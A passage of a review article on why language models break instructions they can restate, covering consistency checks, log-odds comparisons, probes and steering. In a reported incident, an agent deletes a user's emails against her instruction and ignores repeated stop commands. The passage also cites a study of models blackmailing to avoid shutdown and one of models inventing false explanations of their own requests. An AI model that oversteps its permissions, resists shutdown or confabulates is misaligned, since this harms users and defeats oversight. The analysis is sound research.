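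There is little evidence on closed models, and it is old. The test requires researchers to write the beginning of the model's reply, which most closed models do not allow. Tsui could test only two, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4, which had average blind spots of 52.5% and 41.4%. The same restriction makes it hard to test the leading models of 2026.

A model that reconsiders its output can also make it worse. In Tsui's test, the text the model reconsiders always contains an error, so reconsidering can only help. On the altered problems of Jang and colleagues, models often read the problem correctly at first, then went back to the familiar reading when they reconsidered.

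## Does a correct restatement in a separate query show that the instruction was understood during generation?

Researchers often run the knowledge check in a separate query, as Wu and colleagues did with base-9 addition and Jaiswal and colleagues did with wrong diagnoses of bugs. To conclude from such a check that the model understood the instruction when it answered, one has to argue roughly like this:

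- The model restates the instruction correctly when someone asks.
- The same model, with the same weights (the internal numbers set by training), gave the wrong answer after reading the same instruction.
- So it understood the instruction while it was producing that answer.

A correct restatement in a separate query does not show that the model understood the instruction during generation, because the weights only determine what a model computes from a particular input. *The Generation-Recognition Asymmetry* (2026) makes the related point that when a model both writes and evaluates text, the weights stay the same but the mode of use changes. If a model can report how many passengers the boat holds in a river-crossing puzzle, its weights allow it to extract that fact from the puzzle, but it may not do so when asked how many crossings the farmer needs.

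Asking about the boat also points the model to the sentence about the boat, which asking about crossings does not do. The question about crossings has a well-known wrong answer that competes with the right one, while the check has little competition of that kind.

Checks that ask for a verdict are also easier because a model can answer "true" or "false" in one token, whereas a full answer takes many tokens and the model can go wrong at each one. *The Future of Facts* (2026) compares these checks to recognizing a name on a list, which people find easier than remembering it.

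### Two runs of the same model can differ

Even if the two questions were equally easy, chance could produce what looks like a knowing-doing gap. Suppose a model registers that the boat holds both the man and the goat in 70% of runs, and answers correctly in exactly those runs. It restates the condition correctly in 70% of runs as well. A researcher who runs the check and the puzzle separately will get these results on average:

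| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct restatement | 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% | 0.7 × 0.3 = 21% |
| Wrong restatement | 0.3 × 0.7 = 21% | 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% |

In 21% of the pairs, the model restates the condition correctly but gets the puzzle wrong. That is 30% (21/70) of the pairs in which it restates the condition correctly, although it never registers the condition and then gives the default answer.

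In this example, a careful researcher could spot the problem, because pairs with a wrong restatement and a right answer are as common as the reverse. That warning sign mostly disappears if the check is easier than the puzzle. If the model passes the check 95% of the time, 28.5% of the pairs have a correct restatement and a wrong answer, and only 3.5% have the opposite. There is still no override in any run, but the result looks like a strong knowing-doing gap.

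The size of the false gap depends on how the failures are spread over the puzzles. If the model always registers the condition in 70 puzzles out of 100 and never in the other 30, two runs of the same puzzle will always agree. When the check and the puzzle are equally easy and r is the rate for each puzzle, the share of false gaps is

average of r(1 − r) = r̄(1 − r̄) − Var(r),

where r̄ is the average rate and Var(r) is its variance across puzzles. With a rate of 90% for half of the puzzles and 50% for the rest, the average is still 70%, but the share of false gaps falls from 21% to 17%.

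Repeated sampling solves part of this problem. If a model passes the check in 100 of 100 runs and solves the puzzle in 40 of 100, luck does not explain the difference. But separate runs of one puzzle are independent, so matching a particular restatement with a particular wrong answer adds no information beyond those two rates. The rates show that the model handles the check better than the puzzle, but not what it had registered in the 60 failed runs. The same limitation applies to the ten responses METR got from o3 saying that its plan went against the user's intention.

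### Models as authors and as judges

In September 2023, ChatGPT answered 15 when asked for 7 + 8, but answered "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* (Li, Shrivastava et al., 2023) uses this example to introduce a measure of how often a model's judgements agree with its own answers. A model can fail a separate check on an answer it got right, so the failure does not show that it lacked the knowledge when it answered.

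To keep a model from appearing consistent by approving everything, Li and colleagues sometimes asked it for a deliberately wrong answer as well as a right one, and sometimes had it choose between two texts in random order. GPT-4 was consistent 76% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. It scored about 95% on trivia questions and on rewriting text in a given style, but only 52% on a task about conflicting instructions.

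In that task, the model had to stay true to a persona even when the request conflicted with it. In the printed example, the persona was an advocate of gun control, and the request was to write about the benefits of the Second Amendment, which protects gun ownership in the United States. The model praised the right to bear arms. When asked which of two personas was more likely to have written the text, it chose the supporter of the Second Amendment.

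This resembles a knowing-doing gap, but the judging question did not mention that the persona took priority. A model could answer it by recognizing the opinion in the text, without understanding which instruction it should have followed. The 52% also includes both bad texts that the model judged correctly and good texts that it judged wrongly.

Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *RankAlign*, used a stricter measure that covers many possible answers, including ones the model would rarely give. For each answer they compared two log-odds:

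- as author: log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of writing the answer
- as judge: log(P(yes) / P(no)), when asked whether the answer is correct

A consistent model should rank answers similarly when generating them and when judging them. The small model Gemma-2-2B ranked "fruit" as the most likely continuation of "Olives are a kind of", but answered "No" when asked whether olives are fruit. The correlation between its generating and judging scores was 0.76 for questions about categories and 0.58 for synonyms.

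Rodriguez and colleagues raised the first of these correlations to 0.94 by training the judge to agree with the author. The judge became slightly worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, and its score fell from 97.0 to 93.5. Better agreement between the two roles therefore does not necessarily mean that the model's judgement now guides its answers.

Some disagreement is also not a fault. "Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" can both be correct, and a good judge should accept both, but a good author will write the common term more often. A follow-up by Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, corrects for this by subtracting how likely a text is in general:

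corrected score = log P(text | request) − log P(text).

One of their requests was for an email with at least ten placeholders in square brackets. The model assigned a higher probability to a short email with too few placeholders than to one that followed the instruction, although it rejected the short email when acting as judge. Suppose the short email has a log-probability of −60 with the request and −80 without it, while the correct email has −90 and −140. The short email is still more likely given the request, but the request raises its log-probability by only 20, compared with 50 for the correct email.

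On instructions of this kind, Gemma-2-9b's uncorrected scores ranked a correct text above an incorrect one 57.5% of the time, barely better than chance. The corrected scores did so 81% of the time. So the instruction did favour the texts that followed it, and much of the apparent gap came from how common or short a text was. Most of this evidence comes from texts another model wrote, which may differ from what Gemma would write. The correction is also imperfect, since it reduced the correlation between the two roles from 0.34 to 0.22 on a programming task.

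Separate checks may be no more reliable with newer models. *UQ* (2025), which tests models on unsolved questions, found that the gap between models' ability to answer questions and their ability to judge answers tended to widen as models became more capable, though the trend was noisy. If judging improves faster than answering, a correct verdict is weaker evidence of what guided the answer.

### An agent that remembered after being reminded

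In February 2026 Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, watched an AI agent delete emails from her inbox against her instructions. The agent was OpenClaw, open-source software that lets a language model act on a user's accounts. After it had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox, Yue gave it access to her real one and asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to".

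The agent started deleting emails anyway. Willison (2026) describes on his weblog a screenshot of the conversation, in which the agent runs a command labelled "Nuclear option" to remove everything older than 15 February that wasn't on a list of emails to keep. Over three minutes Yue asked what it was doing, told it not to do that, then to stop, and finally wrote "STOP OPENCLAW". It carried on until she ran to her computer and shut down the processes.

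Yue blamed compaction. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so OpenClaw replaces the older part of a long conversation with a summary. By her account, her large inbox triggered this and the summary dropped her instruction. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records this as her report, not as an established cause. Yue also had some doubts. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she had previously deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, but thought she might have missed something.

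The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports the exchange that followed. Yue wrote, "I asked you to not action on anything until I approve" and asked whether the agent remembered. It replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." It apologized and said it had saved the rule to its memory.

Yue's question had just restated the rule and described the deletions, so the model could have written its reply even if the rule had been missing from its context when it deleted the emails. The reply therefore isn't evidence of what guided the deletions, even though it reads like an admission that the agent knew the rule at the time.

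The agent added one detail, that it had not shown her a plan first. It could have guessed this or looked up the original instruction after she asked. OpenClaw's *Compaction*, a help page from a version later than the incident, explains that the full conversation stays on disk and that compaction changes only what the model sees next. A better test would have been to ask "What did I tell you to do with my inbox?" when the agent had no access to the saved conversation. Even a correct answer would show only that the instruction was in the context when she asked.

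If Yue's account of the compaction is right, the model no longer had the instruction when it started deleting, so the first deletions were not a knowing-doing gap. It is harder to explain why the model continued after she told it to stop, since those messages were too recent for a summary to have replaced them. If they reached the model while it was working, it ignored clear instructions. But the software may have held them until the current task ended, and the screenshot doesn't show which happened.

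### Models that misquote their own request

Ou (2026), in *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests*, made models misquote a request that was still in their context. In one case the request was to write a haiku about a cellphone. Ou recorded the model's internal activity as it prepared to write a haiku about a quark instead, removed the part that such requests have in common, and added the rest to its activity at the end of the cellphone prompt:

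h ← h + v,

where h is the activity on the cellphone prompt and v is the part specific to quarks. The text of the prompt stayed the same, and Ou made no further changes once the model began to write.

Ou did this with six open reasoning models and eight pairs of topics. When told to quote their request word for word, the models gave the injected topic in 47 of the 48 combinations. Four of the models wrote haikus clear enough to score, and 95 of those 96 haikus were about the injected topic. The effect was specific to the topic. As one model wrote the haiku, words for a topic had an average probability of 0.84 when Ou had injected that topic and 0.05 when Ou had injected a different one.

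Adding a sentence to the prompt that named the real topic barely helped, and only 3% of the haikus were then about that topic alone. With this warning, the smallest Qwen-based model made up a story about the user to explain the conflict in almost half of its chains of thought. In one run, it reasoned that the user "probably wanted blockchain but wrote mitochondria by mistake", and then wrote about mitochondria. The models that called a changed puzzle condition a typo gave a similar reason, but the real cause was uncertain in that case. Here the explanation was false, because Ou had inserted the topic.

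These results show that a restatement can reflect what is steering the model instead of what the user asked. The models were still processing the real topic. In the two models Ou examined more closely, attention to the word for the real topic (how strongly the computation drew on that word) was higher than usual, but blocking that attention did not change the haiku's topic.

In ordinary use, no one inserts internal activity from another request into a model. An altered version of a famous puzzle could have a similar effect if it produces much the same internal activity as the original, but Ou did not test this. All six models were fairly small, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and a model without reasoning training showed the effect only weakly.

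### Checks closer to the answer

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by placing the check in the same run as the answer or in a branch of that run. The table compares these designs with a separate query.

| Design | Same run as the answer? | Does a question point to the instruction? | Can the check change the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate query | No | Yes | No |
| Restating on request before answering | Yes | Yes | Yes |
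| Unprompted restatement in the chain of thought | Yes | No | No |
| Branching off just before the answer | Up to the branch | Yes | No |

Having the model restate the instruction before it answers puts the restatement and the answer in the same run. If it writes that the boat holds both and then gives seven crossings, the correct statement was in its context when it wrote "seven". But the model may have copied the words without understanding them. Writing them may also remind the model to comply, so the failure rate may differ from the rate when it answers without restating the instruction.

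Ou's experiment gives some evidence on this design. When a model had been warned and its quotation mentioned the real topic, the haiku still failed to follow that topic in 83 of 90 cases. But mentioning the topic is a weak test of whether a model restated the instruction correctly, and one of these "quotations" was a line of verse about a supernova. Ou describes the quotation and the haiku as two readings of the same run in one place and as separate arms of the experiment in another, so some of the 90 pairs may come from different runs.

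An unprompted restatement in the chain of thought avoids the reminder that a separate query gives. The measure Jang and colleagues used on altered puzzles, p-pass@1, relies on a check of this kind within one run. However, such a restatement doesn't show whether the written reasoning produced the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes two routes from prompt to answer, one through the chain of thought and one direct. If the prompt shapes the answer directly, the chain of thought could restate the instruction perfectly and have no effect on the answer.

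Models sometimes bypass their written reasoning. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews evidence that they keep writing long after settling on an answer, and that their written reasoning reflects the real process better when the task requires such reasoning. Altered puzzles are a particular concern because many have trivial answers that need no written reasoning.

The absence of a restatement does not show that the model missed the instruction either. Researchers have added hints to questions and checked whether models that relied on a hint mentioned it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning did so less than 20% of the time. A model could likewise register a changed condition without writing it down.

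Researchers can test whether a chain of thought affects the answer by changing the chain and checking whether the answer changes. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier work that cut chains short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased them. *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) describes a test that changes the prompt instead. For example, if the chain gives a boat's size as the deciding factor, the researcher makes the boat smaller in the prompt and checks whether the answer changes as that reasoning implies.

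Editing a model's chain of thought by hand can give misleading results, because the model may ignore or correct a sentence it would not have written. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, therefore had models rewrite their own chains from a chosen sentence onwards. They studied a fictional scenario in which models blackmail someone, often after writing that they must protect themselves from a shutdown. Regenerating the text until these apparent statements of motive no longer appeared barely changed the models' decisions. Sentences that planned the blackmail had more effect.

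The same method could test whether a restatement affects the answer. A researcher could regenerate the chain until it no longer mentioned that the boat holds both, then compare how often the model answers "seven" with and without the restatement. If the rate stayed the same, the restatement probably did not affect the answer, though the condition in the prompt could still have influenced it directly.

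Another experiment in the study shows how something can influence a model's answer without appearing in the text. Macar and colleagues gave a model 40 multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, and selected chains of thought that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then copied the beginning of each chain into a prompt without the hint and let the model finish. The more of the chain they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual because the hint had biased many small steps. The model also wrote "Wait" 30% less often when it had a hint. A famous solution could gradually bias a chain in the same way, which would fit the drift that Jang and colleagues measured in chains that began on the altered problem.

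A researcher can stop the model just before it answers and copy the context. In some copies the model answers the puzzle, and in others it answers a question about the boat. All copies share the same chain of thought, so earlier differences between runs cannot explain a mismatch between the two answers. Sampling each kind many times shows how often the model gets each one right from the same point. But the question about the boat is still new input, and the model may work out its reply only after reading it.

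None of these designs addresses the possibility that the check is easier than the task. Psychologists have disagreed about the same problem in children who state a card-sorting rule and then break it, since stating the rule may demand less than sorting by it. The check should therefore be as hard as the task and differ only in that no familiar answer competes with the correct one. Malek and colleagues came close to this by retelling trivial puzzles as unfamiliar stories. A model that solves the retold version can do the reasoning, so inability and shallow restatement are less likely explanations for its failure on the original puzzle. But it may not have done that reasoning there, because it could have reached the familiar answer before working out what the change meant.

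## Does an instruction still affect an answer that breaks it?

Researchers can test whether an instruction affected an answer without asking the model about it. They run the same prompt with and without the instruction and compare the probabilities of the competing answers. When the model answers wrongly despite the instruction, the instruction should still have shifted probability towards the right answer if override is the cause, but should have changed nothing if disconnection is.

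The usual unit for this comparison is log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of two answers:

log-odds = ln(P(right answer) / P(default answer)).

In the goat puzzle, suppose the sentence about the roomy boat raises the probability that the model answers "one" crossing from 0.02 to 0.30 and lowers the probability of "seven" from 0.90 to 0.60. The log-odds of "one" against "seven" then rise by 3.1, from ln(0.02/0.90), or −3.8, to ln(0.30/0.60), or −0.7. Because the log-odds are still below zero, "seven" remains the more likely answer.

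An instruction that adds 3 to an answer's log-odds multiplies its odds by about 20. This can raise the answer's probability from 30% to 90%, or from 0.1% to 2%. The second change is easy to overlook when measured in probability, but it is as large as the first in log-odds.

A shift does not prove that the model understood the instruction, because any sentence containing the word "one" might make "one" a more likely answer. The comparison therefore needs a control prompt that is as similar as possible but does not contain the same instruction.

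### Defining "doctor" as "forest"

*Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (Wang, 2026) measures how a word's familiar meaning competes with a temporary one. One prompt states that a glossary defines "doctor" as "forest", then asks for a word related to "doctor" using only the glossary. The glossary supports the answer "forest", while the usual meaning of "doctor" supports "hospital". The control prompt replaces both uses of "doctor" with a word that has weak associations, such as "class". The design draws on the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour.

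For each prompt, Wang calculated the margin ln P(forest) − ln P(hospital). Interference is the margin with a neutral word minus the margin with "doctor". In the instruction-trained version of Gemma-2-2B, the margin was 16.78 with the neutral word "class", so "forest" was about 19 million times as likely as "hospital". With "doctor", the margin was 8.03, so "forest" was about 3,000 times as likely. The interference was therefore 8.75, or 8.61 when Wang averaged over six neutral words.

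The model therefore preferred the glossary's answer in both cases. The default affected an answer that followed the instruction, so this example doesn't show an instruction affecting an answer that breaks it. It does show that a default and an instruction can influence the same answer at once, which the override explanation requires. The score covers only the two chosen words, so it would miss a model that answered "tree", arguably the best word for something related to a forest.

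Wang tested 176 redefined words, each in four wordings, on 11 open models with up to 9 billion parameters. Each model's average interference was positive, ranging from 1.31 to 2.71. Interference was largest (3.97) when the new meaning was unrelated to the old one, as with "doctor" and "forest", and smallest (1.16) when it was the opposite, as when the prompt defined "small" as "big".

If the familiar meaning causes the interference, stronger associations should cause more of it. Wang measured their strength by asking for a word related to "doctor", with no glossary, and comparing the model's preference for "hospital" with its preference for "forest". For unrelated meanings, each extra unit of preference for the familiar word was associated with 0.20 more units of interference. The figure was 0.19 for technical meanings, such as "thread" for a process, and 0.15 for words with a second established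 meaning, such as "jaguar" for a car. For opposites it was 0.03, indistinguishable from zero. Those prompts asked for "a synonym of" the word instead of a related word, which may explain the exception.

Wang then used activation patching, which copies internal activity from one run of a model into another to see how the output changes. The experiment used opposites and five models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. Wang copied activity from the neutral run into the run with the familiar word at the word being defined, its new meaning and the word in the question. This restored between 92% and 106% of the lost margin, depending on the model.

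Part of that result is unsurprising, because copying the activity at the defined word and the question word is almost the same as replacing the familiar word with the neutral one. The activity at the new meaning is more informative, because the new meaning is the same word in both prompts. When Wang took that activity from a different item and left the other two copies unchanged, the recovery fell in all 142 cases.

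In Gemma-2-2B, the matching patch lowered the familiar answer's score by 3.7 and hardly changed the new answer's score, so the margin grew. The mismatched patch lowered the familiar answer's score by 6.0 but the new answer's by 8.0, so the margin shrank. The size of the 8.0-point drop is partly an effect of the method, since the other item usually had a different target word. The patching also cannot explain why stronger associations cause more interference, because Wang patched only opposites, where stronger associations did not have that effect.

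### Walking to the car wash

In February 2026 a question spread on social media. A user wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. The car has to be there, so the answer is to drive, but most chatbots recommended walking. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) prints such replies from Gemini and DeepSeek, one of which suggests driving only for people who have trouble walking. According to the paper, the stated distance led the models to ignore the need for the car completely.

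The need to bring the car follows from the user's goal, not from an instruction in the question, so a model that recommends walking may never have worked it out. The failure is a knowing-doing gap only if a separate check shows that the model grasped the requirement. The same comparison of probabilities can still show whether the requirement had any effect.

In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made this comparison with seven open models. They calculated a score, ln P(walk) − ln P(drive), which is positive when "walk" is the more likely answer. They varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and compared the car wash with a coffee shop, where walking is sensible if the shop is nearby. If the need for the car determined the answer, the car wash score should stay below zero at every distance.

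| Model | Coffee shop, 10 m | Car wash, 10 m | Average shift over all distances | Car wash score first favours driving at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | −10.1 | 1 km |
| Qwen3-8B | +13.8 | +5.0 | −4.9 | 200 m |
| Qwen3-14B | +17.8 | +11.8 | −7.1 | 500 m |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | −2.9 | 2 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +6.1 | +2.4 | −2.4 | 1 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | −2.0 | 3 km |
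| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | −2.5 | 10 m |

In every model, the preference for walking was weaker for the car wash than for the coffee shop. For Qwen3.5-27B, the odds in favour of walking at 10 metres were about 450 to 1 for the coffee shop and 11 to 1 for the car wash. Six of the seven models still preferred walking at 100 metres. GPT-OSS-120B preferred driving at every distance, but mainly because its preference for walking was weak to begin with.

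Li, Zhang and colleagues conclude that the requirement lowers the preference for walking by a roughly constant amount, whatever the distance. For Qwen3-8B, however, the drop was 8.8 at 10 metres, against an average of 4.9. They also point out that the two curves have the same shape, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.97. But correlation doesn't measure steepness, so it would be just as high if the car wash curve were half as steep.

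These results count against the claim that the models completely ignored the need for the car, but the coffee shop is not a close enough control to settle it. Only the car wash prompts mention a car, and the word "car" alone may make "drive" more likely. A better control would be an errand at the car wash that doesn't need the car, such as buying a gift card. The researchers did replace the goal within the car wash prompt, for example with buying a coffee. If the need for the car caused the shift, this should have made walking more likely in every model, but the effects were fairly small and went in both directions.

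The scores also come from an artificial setting, because the researchers added the word "Final:" and read off the probabilities without letting the models write anything. Writing first can help. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) found that it did when prompts made Claude state the task before answering. But models that write first can still often be wrong. GPT-OSS-120B got only 32% right when it wrote its own answers to similar questions, in which some object had to be at the destination.

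Another experiment in *The Model Says Walk*, with much closer controls, uses 100 pairs of everyday questions in which a small edit, such as changing a couch to a lamp, removes a requirement and reverses the sensible choice. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, chose the action that the requirement calls for in 80% to 100% of cases when it applied, and in 12% to 39% when it didn't. The requirement therefore changed most of their answers. The models did worst on questions of the car wash type, where they averaged 73% and GPT-5.4 scored 47%.

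The pairs also show that a model can give the right answer by default. Claude Opus 4.6 made the right choice every time a requirement applied, but it made the same choice in 18% of cases where the requirement was absent. A model that says "drive" may be recommending the more cautious option out of habit.

### Forbidding the obvious word

An instruction can also forbid the default answer by name. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 2,500 prompts with an obvious one-word answer, such as a question asking for the capital of France. In one condition, the model had to answer in one word. In the other, it also had to avoid using the obvious word, which in this example is "Paris".

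When the forbidden word had a probability below 0.2 without the ban, the model used it in 5% of its answers despite the ban. When that probability was at least 0.8, the model used it in 44%. This increase is what we would expect if a strong default overrides the instruction. Some of these prompts are unfair, though. For example, "Paris" is the only correct one-word answer to the question about France, so the model has to break the ban to answer correctly in one word.

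When the model always chose the likeliest token, it broke the ban on 624 of the 2,500 prompts. Rana compared P₀ and P₁ in these failures.

| What the ban did to the forbidden word's probability | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Lowered it by more than 0.1 | 39.9% |
| Lowered it by 0.1 or less, or left it unchanged | 32.9% |
| Raised it | 27.2% |

Failures in which the ban lowered the probability substantially fit override. The instruction worked in the right direction but not strongly enough.

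Many of the failures in which little changed may not be cases of disconnection, because Rana measured the change in probability instead of log-odds. If the ban lowered the probability of "Paris" from 0.99 to 0.90, the difference would be only 0.09, so the case would count as little changed. But the odds would have fallen from 99:1 to 9:1, a drop of 2.4 in log-odds. About 70% of the failures had a P₀ of at least 0.8, where this problem is greatest. The true share of failures in which the ban had almost no effect is probably well below a third.

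When naming the banned word made it more likely, the closest of the four explanations is shallow restatement, because the model seems to have responded to the word "Paris" without applying the "do not". Disconnection is ruled out because the ban clearly affected the answer, and override doesn't fit because the ban strengthened the default answer instead of opposing it. The model obeyed on three quarters of the prompts, so it is not generally unable to process a ban. The word's probability also rose in 12.8% of the prompts where the model obeyed, so a rise does not always lead to failure.

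The model paid more attention to the forbidden word than to "Do not" in 90% of failures and 93% of successes, so this pattern does not explain why it fails in some cases and succeeds in others.

Rana found a clearer difference in the last few of the model's 28 layers, the successive stages of its computation. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes the information at each position. For prompts with a P₀ of at least 0.8, the last layer's feed-forward part raised the forbidden word's score by 12.4 in failures and 9.7 in successes, while its attention part lowered the score by 0.8 in failures and 1.2 in successes. The two effects differed only in size between failures and successes, which again fits override, at least for strong defaults.

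Patching points to the same late layers. When Rana copied the last layer's activity from the run without the ban into the run with the ban, the forbidden word's probability rose by 0.38 in successes, because the copy removed the ban's effect. In failures, copying from late layers lowered the probability by up to 0.15, so the ban had on average made the word more likely in those runs. Rana chose equal numbers of prompts from each range of P₀, so that average gives too much weight to weak defaults, where naming the word typically backfires. All of these results come from one fairly small model.

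### One instruction against fifty contrary turns

The default can also come from the conversation instead of from training. Camassa and Shiller (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, told models to answer every question with "USA". They then inserted up to 50 turns in which the assistant appeared to answer "EU", and asked one more question. Other versions used sentences such as "The earth is round" or tasks such as translating into Russian.

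With fixed answers like "USA", the 13 models' average rates of following the instruction ranged from 1% for Qwen3 235B to 99% for Llama 3.3 70B. Four models had fallen to 50% or below after one contrary turn, and nine after three. Llama 3.3 still followed the instruction 95% of the time after 50 contrary turns. On tasks with longer, more varied answers, such as translation, copying the previous reply word for word would not work, and the models followed the instruction more often, averaging 43% compared with 27% for fixed answers.

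Preferences from training also affected how often a model followed instructions. Claude Opus 4.6 followed 87% of instructions to repeat statements such as "I love being helpful" when the pattern contradicted them. When Camassa and Shiller swapped the instruction and the pattern, it followed only 6%.

A sudden switch from the instruction to the pattern does not mean that the instruction suddenly stopped having an effect. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) treats examples in the context as evidence that adds up in log-odds, with each new example adding a little less than the one before. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) uses a similar model with a tipping point. In simplified form,

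log-odds of the pattern = b + γN^(1 − α),

where N is the number of examples, γ is the strength of the evidence, α describes how quickly new examples lose force, and b is the starting point, which is negative if the model initially favours another answer. Suppose the instruction sets b at −4, γ is 2 and α is 0.5. The probability of the pattern is then 12% after one contrary turn, 50% after four and 88% after nine. The instruction subtracts the same amount throughout, but a researcher who sees only the likeliest answer would see it obeyed at first and then ignored.

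Camassa and Shiller's results are compatible with this but can't confirm it. The researchers recorded each model's answers but not the probabilities, and they report no conversations without the instruction. Runs where a model wrote "USA" show that the instruction affected the answer, since nothing else would make a model answer a chemistry question that way. Runs where it wrote "EU" could equally be override or disconnection.

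Some models may also have followed the pattern because the user had received "EU" 50 times without objecting and so seemed to have changed their mind. In one version, Camassa and Shiller told six models in advance that the researchers had written the earlier answers. This raised the rate for Gemma-3 12B from 14% to 54% and raised it by less for four others, but Llama 3.3 fell from 100% to 52%. The researchers attributed this drop to the small sample, although one that large over 15 trials at each of several lengths is unlikely to be chance.

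Hermes-4 70B, with its chain of thought on, showed the study's clearest gap between stating an instruction and carrying it out. After eight turns that went against the instruction, it restated the instruction, identified the earlier "EU" answers as mistakes and wrote that "every answer should be 'USA'" from then on, but then answered "EU". In another run, it treated the user's request for Russian as probably a mistake and translated into French, the same kind of behavior Jang and colleagues saw with altered puzzles.

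Inability is an unlikely explanation for the run that ended in "EU", because the model had just written "USA" several times. Turning on the chain of thought raised the model's average on fixed answers from 2% to 68%, so its reasoning usually influences its answers, but it may not have done so in this run. One could check by measuring the log-odds of "USA" against "EU" just before the answer, with and without the reasoning in the context.

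## Can the right answer be found inside a model that gives the wrong one?

Log-odds show how an instruction changed the final probabilities, but not what the model computed before reaching them. Each layer of a model produces a vector for every token in the context. Researchers can read these vectors directly, and in some models that answer wrongly, they have found what looks like the right answer.

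### Two ways to read a layer

To train a probe, researchers run a model on many labelled examples, such as sentences marked true or false, and save the internal vector h from one layer for each example. They then fit a weight for each number in the vector, and a constant b, so that

P(true) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + b)))

is high for true sentences and low for false ones. Here w·h means multiplying each number in h by its weight and adding up the results. The researchers test the probe on sentences they left out of the training, and the model itself stays the same throughout. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) compares this to brain imaging, where researchers train similar classifiers on scans. Each point in a scan averages the activity of hundreds of thousands of neurons, whereas researchers can record every number in a model exactly.

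The logit lens applies the output layer, which scores every token, to the vector from an earlier layer instead of the last one, and needs no training. In the goat puzzle, it might give "one" at layer 12 and "seven" at layer 20. These answers are rough, because earlier layers may encode tokens in a different form from the last layer. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, therefore also used a tuned lens, which first translates each layer's vector into the last layer's form. They compared the right answer with up to eight answers to similar questions and counted it as readable only if it scored highest.

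The usual objection to such methods is that the model may not use the information a probe detects. A probe can succeed by detecting something that only correlates with the label, and even if it detects the right information, later layers may not use it.

A probe can be right where the model is wrong even if the model did not lose the answer before its output. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) gives an example. Suppose the right answer Z is 0 or 1, the internal vector contains Z, and the model gives answer 0 a score of 0 and answer 1 a score of Z − 2. When the right answer is 1, the scores are 0 and −1, so the model wrongly answers 0, while a probe that reads Z from the vector is right every time. Z still affects the output, because answer 1 scores −1 when it is right and −2 when it is wrong, but the increase is too small to change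 the model's answer.

Override would produce this pattern. Under disconnection, answer 1 would score −2 in both cases, but the probe would perform just as well, so a probe alone cannot distinguish these explanations.

### The hazards that a clinical model missed

The clinical study *Interpretability without actionability* reports a 53-point gap between its probe and the model's text. It subtracts the percentage of hazards the text flagged (45.1%) from the probe's ranking score (98.2%), but these figures measure different things. Comparing accuracy is fairer. The probe labelled 96% of the 400 cases correctly and the text 70%, a gap of 26 points.

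Part of the gap comes from how the researchers scored the text. Their software searched each reply for phrases such as "call your doctor". But the prompt said a care coordinator had passed on the patient's message, so the model often advised contacting the patient's healthcare provider instead. The software could count that as a miss. With a refined set of phrases, the detection rate rose to 72.9%.

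The probe's task was also easier than it seems, because a physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A classifier that could only tell written cases from real messages would be right 80% of the time, more often than the model's text was under the original scoring. The probe already scored 96.4% at the earliest layer, where the model has done little processing. Because the researchers averaged the vectors over all the tokens in a case, the probe's input at that layer is close to a summary of which words the case contains. Its high score is therefore weak evidence that the model had recognized the hazards.

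The researchers then tried to correct the output by changing the model's internal activity, which is called steering. One attempt used another model, Steerling-8B, which has 33,732 built-in medical concepts that researchers can turn up or down. The other three used Qwen. In one, the researchers split its activity into thousands of features and fixed the 20 most associated with hazards at the level they typically had when the model detected one. In the other two, they took the average difference in activity between hazards the model had caught and hazards it had missed, and added it at layer 22 or 23. The paper counts these last two as separate methods, but they are nearly the same.

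| Change to the model | Missed hazards corrected | Detected hazards lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling, hazard concepts turned off | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling, random concepts turned off | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen, hazard features fixed | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen, difference added at layer 22 (strength 5) | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen, difference added at layer 23 (strength 10) | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |
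| Qwen, random direction (strength 5) | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 |

Adding the difference did better than a random change, but it left at least three quarters of the missed hazards uncorrected. Even that success is uncertain, because the paper doesn't report how many harmless cases the steered model flagged. Steering that simply made Qwen flag more cases of all kinds, harmless or hazardous, would also correct missed hazards and lose few detected ones.

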